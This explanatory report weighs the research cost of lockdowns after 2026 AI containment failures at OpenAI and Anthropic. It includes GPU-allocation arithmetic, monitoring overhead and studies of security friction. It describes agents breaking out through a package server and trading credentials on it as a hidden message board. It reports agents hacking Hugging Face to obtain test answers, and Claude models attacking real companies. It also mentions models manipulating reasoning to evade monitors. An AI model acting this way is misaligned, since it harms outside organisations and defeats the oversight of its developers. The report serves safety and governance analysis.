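# How much research slowdown to accept after an AI containment failure

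## The 2026 containment failures and the restrictions that followed

Companies that develop advanced AI models train and test them on internal research computers long before release. The models write and execute code during this work, so the developer confines them to environments with few outside connections. A *containment failure* occurs when a model reaches systems or networks that its developer meant to keep it away from. The developer may respond with a *lockdown*, a set of restrictions on its own research infrastructure, such as cutting network connections, tightening the rules on where code may run, or halting some training. The *containment gain* is the amount by which these restrictions reduce the probability or harm of another failure. The *research slowdown* is the share of research progress that the developer loses in a given period because of the restrictions.

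How much research slowdown to accept, and for how much gain, became a practical question in July 2026. Models under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI then locked down much of its research infrastructure. Within weeks, its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found failures of its own and paused part of its training.

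### Sandboxes, training runs and tests

A *workload* is a single job on the research computers, such as a training run or a test. In many workloads, the model now uses a computer by writing a command, which a program executes, then reading the result and writing the next command. Engineers call a model running in this loop an *agent*. The commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, which can include ordinary tasks such as editing a slide deck.

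A sandbox separates the code inside it from the host machine, so that a faulty or hostile program cannot touch other people's jobs. It also limits *outbound access*, the code's ability to send requests to other networks, including the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, before July a central container service gave each run its own sandbox with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. The service set the network rules separately from the sandbox itself. Some datasets ran with no internet access, while others could read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

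Many workloads also needed software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public sites. To avoid opening the sandboxes to those sites, OpenAI ran an internal package server, JFrog's Artifactory. The sandboxes requested packages from the server, which downloaded them from the internet.

Training depends heavily on this machinery. In a *reinforcement learning (RL) run*, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the model according to the reward each attempt earns. If the tasks involve using a computer, every attempt needs a sandbox, and OpenAI's investigators later reviewed millions of attempts. An evaluation uses much the same equipment to measure what the model can do or how it behaves, but leaves the model unchanged.

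Released models come with safeguards. Classifiers, programs that recognize dangerous requests or outputs, block some uses. Standing instructions steer the model away from harmful actions, and in OpenAI's coding product a second model can review risky commands before they run. Developers switch off many of these safeguards when they test an unreleased model's ability to attack computer systems. If a classifier blocks the model halfway through a task, the test doesn't measure what the model could have done, and the developer needs to know that to decide which safeguards the released version requires.

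In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the standing instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT. The earlier tests lacked these safeguards, so the most dangerous ability was tested with the fewest other protections, and safety depended almost entirely on the sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges the same dependence, stating that testing without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

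### The intrusion into Hugging Face

ExploitGym, the evaluation at the center of the incident, contains 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no solution. Agents rarely gave up on these unsolved tasks and instead searched for the answers elsewhere.

On July 8, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package server to reach the internet. They also used the server as a message board, where agents on separate tasks left one another passwords, techniques and requests for help. Of the tasks mentioned on the board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. Between July 10 and July 13, they used login credentials found on the public internet, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands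 on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. OpenAI says that one internal research model, which it had trained for persistence and never meant to release, did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, played a smaller part.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, investigators linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on July 20, and the company disclosed the link the next day. An internal team had already seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out the package server, which OpenAI rebuilt before letting cybersecurity evaluations resume on July 7. The lockdown therefore began late, while the agents were still extending their access to OpenAI's own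 research systems.

### OpenAI's lockdown in order

OpenAI restricted evaluations first. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. In those hours, agents had taken administrator control of a research cluster, an example of the harm a slow stop can allow. By July 20, OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs everywhere and removed the evaluation from its internal catalogue. Less risky cybersecurity evaluations were not automatically cleared to resume either.

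The broadest step came the same day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. The technical report lists several of them. OpenAI at first denied all outbound access from workloads on the service and deleted the private links to its web cache. It required every workload to run in a small virtual machine, which is harder to break out of than an ordinary container because it does not share its operating system's core with the host. It also blocked access to the package server, and later removed the server from the research container service completely.

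For a time, frontier models on the research clusters could not run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a more limited way to run code was restored "fairly quickly", but does not say how long this took. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others had to be rebuilt first. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it patched the flaws.

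OpenAI then restricted the models themselves. By July 23 it had reported that all workloads using the responsible family of research models were shut down, and it had locked the models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that let anyone who holds them run the model. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model at issue and of models derived from it. Responders still found another version in light use on July 29, nine days into the lockdown. Even after a developer decides to quarantine a model, it may need more than a week to find every copy.

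OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while engineers hardened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses (*red-teaming*) and extended monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the pause more narrowly than the earlier posts did, saying that it covered "certain frontier training", including some for Astra, the company's next major model. RL experiments on Astra-class models continued between July 20 and August 6, and OpenAI states that most of them, by share of processors, tested the security fixes.

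OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer, while smaller runs produced evidence about the models' behavior and the new safeguards. The run was still on hold as of the company's August 26 post, and OpenAI restarted it on August 28. Counting from July 20, the delay was at most five and a half weeks. It may have been shorter, since OpenAI has not said when the run would otherwise have been under way.

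At the Black Hat security conference in early August, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he also told the audience "numerous teams are dropping everything" to improve detection and prevention.

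On August 7, OpenAI gave a second reason for restrictions when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for matching safeguards to dangerous abilities, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the safeguards for Astra: isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and monitoring whenever the model acts as an agent. Any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these rules had to stop.

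Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but another model from the same family, with different later training, was among those that broke into OpenAI's package server on July 19.

The Astra rules make it harder to estimate how much the July containment failure slowed research. OpenAI imposed them in response to a finding about capability, and might well have done so even if no model had ever escaped. But it used lessons from July in designing the August restrictions, and by then engineers were moving the same kinds of workload into the same hardened environments because of both the finding and the failure. The July failure therefore explains only part of the August slowdown.

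As of August 18, OpenAI applied its strictest rules to all workloads involving Astra or other cyber models and to all other cybersecurity work. A significant number of workloads remained paused until staff could move them to the new environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety work and to alignment work, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. That order makes sense if the aim is to lose as little risk-reducing research as possible. However, the lockdown still interrupted safety research at the start, because the first thing it stopped was ExploitGym, which is meant to help OpenAI determine which safeguards a model needs.

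### What each restriction blocks

OpenAI has described its controls in more detail than the experiments they delayed, so the right-hand column below is based largely on each system's purpose.

| Restriction | What it blocks | Research it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Requests from a workload to the internet or to other internal networks, apart from approved destinations | Tasks that need web browsing, live data or files stored elsewhere |
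| Code execution | Model-written code running outside a virtual-machine sandbox | RL runs and evaluations on coding and other computer tasks, until teams adapt them |
| Shared services | The common package server and other systems that many workloads can reach | Tasks that install software partway through |
| Privileges | Standing permission for people and programs to enter systems or change settings | Debugging, repairs and setup that previously needed no request |
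| Weights | Loading, copying or further training a quarantined model | Experiments on that model and on its derivatives |
| Monitoring | Nothing in advance, but an alert can halt a run | Runs that set off alarms, including false ones |
| Paused runs | The entire run | Training of the next model, and any work that waits for its results |

The first and third rows are related. The workloads that attacked Hugging Face were already denied direct internet access, the restriction most people would think of first, but their sandboxes could reach the package server, which did have access. OpenAI's new rules for high-risk workloads therefore forbid both direct and indirect routes to the internet. They put one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster, and they prevent a workload from changing its own boundaries. Losing the indirect routes is probably harder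 on researchers than losing direct access. Few training tasks need the open web, but many need software that the sandbox does not already contain, and without the package server somebody has to build it in beforehand.

Cutting outbound access can also encourage the behavior it is meant to contain. In a training run on May 8, a spreadsheet task pointed to files on Google Drive, but the agent's sandbox had no internet connection. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. After long reasoning, the agent tried to break through the package server to reach the files. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left the first request on what became the message board. A lockdown that removes network access from thousands of existing tasks will make more of them impossible unless someone finds and repairs those that relied on the network. For much the same reason, according to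 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable before they run it. This checking takes staff time, which should be included in any estimate of how much the restriction slows research.

Quarantining weights seems to cause little disruption by comparison, at least in this case, because only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model and the company never planned to sell it. The disruption would be far greater if the escaped model were due for release or if other teams used it every day to write their code.

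Unlike the other restrictions, monitoring lets the work go ahead. In the system OpenAI introduced after the incident, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the run.

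OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. How much it further slows research depends on how often the alarms are false and how long a paused run takes to restart, and OpenAI's August posts give neither figure. The one specific claim about its benefit is that, according to OpenAI's retrospective tests, the same monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

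### Anthropic's failures and its narrower pause

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching for containment failures in the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found suspect cases within hours and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. In all, it found three incidents, in which three different Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

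All three incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models. Claude's task in each was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the connection open, so it could reach real systems without breaking out of the test environment. In one case, the model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the system was real.

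Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but it has since changed its mind. In a later assessment, it reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed, and a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts that found nothing else of similar severity. After rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence, the company concluded that they had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. If an open connection were the whole problem, a lockdown could close it and let training continue, but there would be a case for restricting training too if training had encouraged the recklessness.

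Other incidents reported in the same weeks are borderline cases under the definition. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its tests, but the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta's case was closer to Anthropic's. A model in development hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the model's test environment, according to a news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026).

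Anthropic stopped two kinds of work, the first of which was cybersecurity evaluation. It paused external evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own internal evaluations. In the meantime, it moved its high-risk internal sandboxes to stronger isolation and built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape the test environment, blocks the action before it executes, ends the task and alerts a person. Both internal and external evaluations were running again by August 31. New rules for the external ones barred internet access by default and required a sandbox check before every evaluation, written limits on what the model may touch, and live monitoring.

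Anthropic also paused "higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks". An RL environment is a set of tasks with their sandbox and scoring, and a single training run uses many. During the pause, the company built a version of its classifier for training, with changes so that the model would not be rewarded for evading it. Most RL had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review, and others an improved classifier. Anthropic's wording implies that RL on lower-risk environments continued throughout, and the company mentions no pause in pretraining, the earlier and larger stage in which a model learns from text.

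Anthropic had begun in April some of what OpenAI did in a hurry in July. It had set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, retired shared internal services and cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Separately, it froze changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month and flagged more than a tenth of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. By its own account, Anthropic overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside companies, which is where all four incidents happened.

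On the day it disclosed the incident, OpenAI warned that its research would slow, and on August 18 it published the length of its RL pause. That same week, Anthropic was saying that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic described its training pause on August 31. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported it alongside the company's earlier position that advancing capabilities created no immediate need to pause. Both statements could be true, because a company can suspend its riskiest training environments without slowing its main program much. Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether this is what happened.

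The durations are hard to compare because the pauses differed in scope. OpenAI paused RL on whole models for two weeks, on top of a shutdown of the service that nearly all tool-using training relied on. Anthropic paused selected environments for "several weeks", but the runs that used them could otherwise continue. Anthropic's pause was longer but may well have been less restrictive.

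## How much research the restrictions cost at OpenAI

On August 18, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has not published a total, but it has released partial figures, which cover changes in how it allocated processors, an estimate of what monitoring uses, and the lengths of its pauses.

The restrictions reduced research in four ways. Processors sat idle when the jobs meant for them could not run, engineers spent time moving workloads into the new environments, monitoring took computing power, and some experiments happened late or not at all. Idle processors and engineering time are mostly temporary losses that shrink as workloads move across, while monitoring takes computing power for as long as it operates. The losses also overlap. If an experiment is three weeks late because engineers needed three weeks to adapt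 it, counting both the delay and the engineers' time as lost research counts some of the loss twice.

### Computing power after July 20

The best evidence on idle processors comes from OpenAI's September 6 report, which charts the GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) allocated to a set of reinforcement learning (RL) workloads. After the company shut down its container service on July 20, RL computing fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI does not give a percentage for this fall, but it was evidently the larger of the two the lockdown caused.

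OpenAI also used 3 million GPU-hours by August 5 to search its logs for traces of the agents. Infrastructure experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued that computing time at between $4 million and $15 million. Spread over the 16 days since July 20, it equals about 7,800 GPUs running continuously. Forlini notes that OpenAI may have taken them from its existing research budget. If the shutdown had left those GPUs idle anyway, the investigation slowed research very little.

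The second fall followed the August 7 rules that confined Astra to higher-security environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week, GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2% and allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These figures are enough to work out the shares that OpenAI left out. Call the Astra-class share of the allocation before August 7 *A* and everything else *O*. The rise in other work equaled 85% of the fall in Astra work:

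0.172 × *O* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

So *O* was about 2.93 times *A*, and Astra-class work had held about 25.5% of the allocation. Nothing replaced 15% of the Astra-class decline, so the total fell by 0.15 × 0.592 × 25.5%, or about 2.3%. By the end of the week, the Astra-class share was down to about 11%. The result does not depend much on OpenAI's rounding. The total would have fallen by 3.2% if the true offset had been 80%, and by 1.4% if it had been 90%.

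The contrast between July and August probably comes from how broad the restrictions were. In July OpenAI shut down a service that nearly all tool-using training shared, so a team that lost its GPUs could not easily switch to another model. In August the new rules applied mainly to one class of model, and work on the others could make up for most of the lost work.

### Why a 2% fall is not a 2% loss

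The 2% figure compares one week of the lockdown with an earlier part of the same lockdown. The July shutdown had already reduced RL computing, and the August percentages are measured from that lower level. Suppose RL computing on August 6 was still 30% below its early July level. A further 2.3% fall would leave it about 32% below, and the 2% figure would omit nearly all of that loss.

The Astra-class baseline is also misleading because most Astra-class computing in the weeks before August 7 went to testing the security fixes, not to ordinary research. If testing made up 60%, the entire 59.2% fall could have come from tests finishing, with no effect on ordinary Astra research, or from the rules stopping all of the ordinary research and about a third of the tests. OpenAI's figures fit both cases, so they are weak evidence about how much Astra research the August rules interrupted.

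OpenAI attributes the 17.2% rise in other models' allocation to *substitution*, in which computing power (or staff) moves from restricted to unrestricted work, and says researchers described finding other uses for GPUs they could no longer use on Astra. But some of the rise may have been recovery, since workloads halted in July were coming back one at a time throughout this period. If other models' allocation was going to rise anyway, total RL computing would have grown that week without the August rules, so the rules reduced it by more than 2%.

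Even where substitution happened, the replacement work may have been less valuable. Out of every 100 GPUs in the analyzed workloads, the Astra-class models lost about 15 and other models gained about 13. The table covers a range of values for the replacement work, assuming that all the work was equally valuable per GPU beforehand.

| Value of the substitute work, per GPU, compared with the work it replaced | Fall in the value of all the analyzed RL work |
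|---|---|
| The same | 2% |
| Three quarters | 5% |
| Half | 9% |
| Nothing | 15% |

OpenAI could have given those GPUs to other models before August 7 and chose not to, which is the usual reason to expect a value below one. That reason is weaker here because so much of the Astra computing went to testing safeguards. Moving a GPU from a sandbox test to an experiment on another model might even speed up capabilities research for a while. But OpenAI needed those tests to restart its paused work, so that gain could lead to a longer delay later.

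The allocation figures also don't measure idle time, because they count GPUs assigned to a job whether or not the job keeps them busy. In an RL run with tools, GPUs can sit waiting while a sandbox starts up or a command finishes. If the hardened sandboxes are slower than the old ones, some computing power is wasted without any change in allocation. OpenAI has not published a comparison of their speeds.

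OpenAI concludes from the August data that computing power generally shifts to other uses when new controls block one of them. That is plausible for a rule that covers a single model. It also means that a developer can report almost unchanged computing totals while its most important project makes no progress.

### The running cost of monitoring

The monitoring overhead of roughly 20% applies only to *inference*, the computing a model needs to produce its output, and OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. An RL run uses a lot of inference, because the model has to generate every attempt at every task, but the overhead does not apply to the computing used to adjust the model afterwards.

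Press coverage has blurred this distinction. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) first reports the figure correctly as an overhead on the monitored workloads, then describes it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Even a cluster that ran nothing but monitored inference would use only a sixth of its compute for monitoring, because every 100 units of inference would need 20 units of monitoring, for a total of 120.

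The loss is smaller for an ordinary RL run. If monitored inference makes up a share *s* of the run's computing, monitoring multiplies the total by 1 + 0.2*s*, so a fixed number of GPUs completes 1 / (1 + 0.2*s*) as much work in the same time. That is about 9% less work when inference is half of the run's computing, and about 5% less when it is a quarter. OpenAI has not published the actual shares. Pretraining involves no tools, so the monitoring requirement doesn't apply to it.

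A loss of this size matters mainly because it continues. Over a year, a 9% reduction in RL work equals nearly five weeks of lost work, more than twice the length of the RL pause. Developers can probably reduce the resources monitoring uses, for instance by having the small detectors pass fewer cases to the more resource-intensive investigators, but they would have to show that the monitoring still catches the same behavior.

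Monitoring can also delay research in ways the computing figures do not show. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports on an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "general AI progress to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". He argues that newer models can manipulate their written reasoning or do without it, which makes that reasoning weaker evidence of what they intend. A company that does not trust its monitoring may hold back a run altogether, and adding GPUs will not shorten that delay.

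### Engineering time, and experiments delayed or dropped

OpenAI has published least about engineering time. The total depends on how many workloads staff had to review or rebuild and how many days each one took, and the company has given neither number. This work would not appear in the GPU chart unless processors stood idle while the engineers worked.

AI agents may have done part of this work. OpenAI reports that agents are good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure, that researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and that one team has stopped holding troubleshooting sessions. Agents are much less reliable at some related tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's October estimates, agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring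 a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a model. Moving an RL workload into a new environment probably involves both kinds of task, so people likely did much of the harder part.

It is easier to measure how long the delays lasted than how much research was lost. The two-week RL pause took up 15% of a thirteen-week quarter. At a steady pace, the pause alone could have reduced the quarter's progress by at most 15%, even if all research had stopped, and plenty continued. The largest RL run started up to five and a half weeks late, but that delay affected one important project, and staff used some of the time to run smaller experiments.

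Astra's release is a less useful measure. On August 7, Axios reported that the development pause could delay the release, and a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration it planned a delay. OpenAI began rolling out the model in early September, about four weeks later. Because the company had not announced a release date, outsiders can't tell how many of those weeks the restrictions added.

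OpenAI may have ended at least one line of research. It quarantined the research model that did most of the hacking, which could mean, according to Fortune (2026), that it had slowed or stopped research in that area. A developer loses more by dropping an experiment than by delaying it, because it never gets the result. But OpenAI had trained this model for persistence, which seems to have been part of why it was dangerous. A developer might reasonably decide not to resume some of that research, in which case stopping it is part of the restriction's purpose.

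As with the Astra rules, OpenAI might have imposed some of the other restrictions even without a containment failure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as telling reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. OpenAI would probably have done some of the engineering work anyway, and the lockdown made it happen sooner. The research slowdown from that work is the disruption caused by rushing it, minus the later work that it saves. Fortune also reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns, so this pause can't be compared with an earlier one at the company.

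### From computing power to research progress

All the GPU figures measure an input to research. Estimating the research slowdown from a fall in computing power also requires knowing what else the research depends on. A simple example with invented numbers shows how much the slowdown can differ from the fall in computing power.

Suppose a team spends ten days on each experiment: four writing the code, four running it and two analyzing the results. It cannot start one step before finishing the previous one. If a restriction halves the team's computing power, the run takes eight days and the whole experiment takes fourteen. The team then completes ten experiments in the time it used to need for fourteen, so a 50% cut in computing power slows its research by 29%.

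Now suppose the team keeps all its computing power but must spend five days adapting the experiment to a new sandbox. The experiment takes fifteen days, a slowdown of 33%. During those five days another team can use the idle GPUs, so a chart of total allocation will show no change. Something like this could have happened at OpenAI in August, when total RL computing barely changed while engineers had yet to adapt many Astra workloads.

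Real teams overlap their work, which reduces both effects. A researcher waiting for a slow run can write the code for the next one. But overlap only helps if there is other useful work to do, and a project that needs the result of one particular large run may have none. OpenAI similarly notes that a failure at any stage of its own research can hold up the entire process.

Counting experiments is not clearly a better way to measure the slowdown than counting GPUs. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, in the middle of the lockdown, but other changes could have raised that number even if the restrictions slowed research. The company's supply of computing power has grown a lot since it began counting in January 2025, and agents have made experiments easier to launch. The count would also rise if researchers replaced one large experiment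 on Astra with several small ones on an older model. And if "active" means that a researcher ran at least one experiment, the average excludes anyone whose work the lockdown stopped completely.

A better measure would compare progress on heavily restricted projects with progress on similar but lightly restricted ones, using milestones chosen before the lockdown. OpenAI presumably has the records to do this. One complication is that the less restricted projects gained GPUs from the others and would have moved faster than usual.

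### When agents do much of the work

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long the agents ran, although Kahn describes it as more than three days of research output for each human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it amounts to 24.8 hours of agent activity for every eight-hour human workday, with many agents running at once. Six hours spent on a failed attempt count as much as six hours spent on a successful one. In the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention.

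The numbers have since risen. In OpenAI's November 18 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, agent running time in October averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so improvement in the agents may account for only part of the rise. The report has no separate section on the July and August restrictions, and the September allocation figures appear to be OpenAI's latest on them.

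Suppose that agents cut the coding in the ten-day experiment from four days to one and the analysis from two days to one, while the run still takes four. The experiment now takes six days. Suppose also that agents can adapt it to a new sandbox in two days instead of five. These numbers are invented too.

| Situation | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 10 days | 6 days |
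| Computing power halved | 14 days (29% slowdown) | 10 days (40% slowdown) |
| Experiment must move to a new sandbox | 15 days (33% slowdown) | 8 days (25% slowdown) |
| Restrictions stop the agents | No change | 10 days (40% slowdown) |

Losing computing power delays research more when teams use agents, because running experiments now takes up most of the schedule. Agents also make workloads easier to move. The slowdown in the last row hardly existed a few years ago, because teams had no tool doing half of their work that a lockdown could take away.

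OpenAI's lockdown seems to have mostly avoided that last problem. The company temporarily stopped frontier models from running code on its research clusters, but by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at public prices, and total use was rising rapidly. By October the median was $2,400. If the restrictions had also covered the coding agents, the slowdown would probably have been much larger. In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, and people may misjudge how much agents help them, but the result suggests how researchers would regard a lockdown that took agents away for three months.

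OpenAI's monitoring rule for Astra covers all inference with tools, including researchers' coding agents as well as training runs. So if researchers give Astra agents twice as much work, monitoring those agents takes roughly twice as much computing power.

When research moves faster, each week of delay loses more progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a complete two-week stop would lose as much progress as a stop of nearly four weeks used to, though the loss would still be 15% of what the company would otherwise have achieved that quarter. The Rundown AI cautions that METR did not run a controlled experiment and that the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

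## What security rules do to people's work

During a lockdown, an AI researcher may wait two days for permission, or drop an idea because testing it would need too many approvals. *Security friction* is the time, effort and interruption that security rules add to work. Researchers studied it long before AI labs had agents to contain, mostly by asking employees about passwords and file transfers, and software teams about releases.

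When a rule takes too much effort to follow, people commonly either give up the work it makes difficult or get around the rule. In a lockdown, giving up work would add to the research slowdown, while getting around the rules would reduce the containment gain.

### How small steps add up

For *Authentication Diary Study* (2014), Steves, Chisnell and colleagues asked employees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to record every time they had to prove their identity over 24 hours, for instance by typing a password or showing a badge. Twenty-three people kept diaries, and 22 of them gave interviews afterwards. Sixteen were researchers, mostly computer scientists, so the group is more like the staff of an AI lab than office workers in general are.

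The study's participants recorded an average of 23 authentications each. In the study's models, a typical password login takes about 14 seconds. If every authentication took that long, the total would be under five and a half minutes, or about 1% of an eight-hour day.

The participants nevertheless found the rules frustrating. Their computers locked after 15 minutes without input, so anyone who stopped to read or think had to log in again. Connecting from outside the campus required a code that changed every 60 seconds, and if the code expired before the system processed it, the person had to start over. Passwords for different systems expired on different dates. One participant estimated that renewing all of them together took between half an hour and a whole day.

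Security steps annoyed people even when they worked. On a scale from 1 to 5, average frustration rose from 1.58 for logins with one element, such as a password, to 2.36 for logins with four. Logins with three elements ran into problems slightly less often than those with one, but their average frustration was still higher, at 2.25. With 23 participants, these differences could partly be chance, but they fit what people said in the interviews about being interrupted.

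Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and proposed an explanation in *The Compliance Budget* for why small security demands add up. People will accept a limited amount of security effort that doesn't help their own work. Each rule uses up some of this *compliance budget*, and when it runs out, they stop following the official requirements. Their decisions depend on the burdens and benefits they perceive, and the perceived burden of a rule may be quite different from the time it takes.

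If this is right, the effect of a new rule depends on how many rules already apply. A researcher who needs one approval will probably get it, but one who already needs a dozen may skip the thirteenth, or get it and neglect an older rule that matters more. A lockdown seems especially likely to exhaust the budget because it adds many rules within days. Seventeen interviews can't show where the limit is, though, and Steves and colleagues point out that people can't quantify their own budget.

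NIST researchers reported a similar weariness among ordinary computer users. Their paper on *security fatigue*, which NIST (2016) announced that October, drew on 40 interviews about people's online activities. CyberScoop reported that a majority showed signs of fatigue, although the researchers had not set out to look for it. *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* (McNeil, 2016) dates the interviews to early 2011, more than five years before the announcement. They are weak evidence about AI researchers, whose rules and skills are very different.

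Ignoring a security rule can be sensible. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued this by weighing the effort of following advice against the harm it prevents, without studying a sample of users. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Advice that completely prevented the attack would save time only if following it took less than one second a day, and Herley argues that most security advice takes far longer.

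That arithmetic gives much less reason to ignore the rules at an AI lab, where one containment failure can stop training for weeks and harm another company. Herley's point about who does the work and who bears the losses still applies. In the 2009 examples, banks absorbed most losses from online fraud, while their customers did the work of preventing it. At a lab, researchers do the work, and an escape mainly harms the company and outsiders. A rule can therefore be well worth having even if most of the researchers it affects would rather skip it.

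### Work that people give up

The NIST participants were unwilling to do anything they thought would compromise security, so some of them gave up or cut back on activities that the rules made difficult. Two stopped using their NIST laptops because of the login that came with disk encryption. One worked from home less, and two others avoided travel, because connecting remotely took so many steps. Another stopped looking for joint software projects with other institutions because security restrictions made it too hard to move code between them.

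The abandoned collaborations may have set research back more than all the password typing, but they would not appear in a log of login times. A lockdown could cause the same kind of loss. A researcher might have two experiments in mind, one that can run today in an approved environment and a better one that needs an exception to the network rules. If the researcher picks the first, no processor sits idle and no project misses a deadline. The choice looks like ordinary substitution, and there is no record of the better experiment because the researcher never proposed it.

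To find such losses, a lab would have to ask its staff what they have stopped trying to do. The diary study cannot show how common these losses are, because it relied on a small group of volunteers describing their own choices. It does suggest that lost work is easiest to miss among conscientious staff, because they neither break the rules nor set off alarms.

### Workarounds, and when a stricter rule contains less

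In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company, in departments such as customer service, finance and IT. All 118 understood that they handled important information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Yet 53 said that security controls had blocked their work, 47 described rules that slowed it down, and 43 had used unofficial methods when a control got in the way.

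Employees used simple methods to get around security rules. Colleagues taught one employee to ask outside contacts to change a file's extension so that it would get through the company's filter. Twelve people stored working files on their laptops because they had trouble with the secure connection. Thirteen mentioned staff using colleagues' logins while they waited for their own. In one case, a new team member received access about four months late, shortly before leaving.

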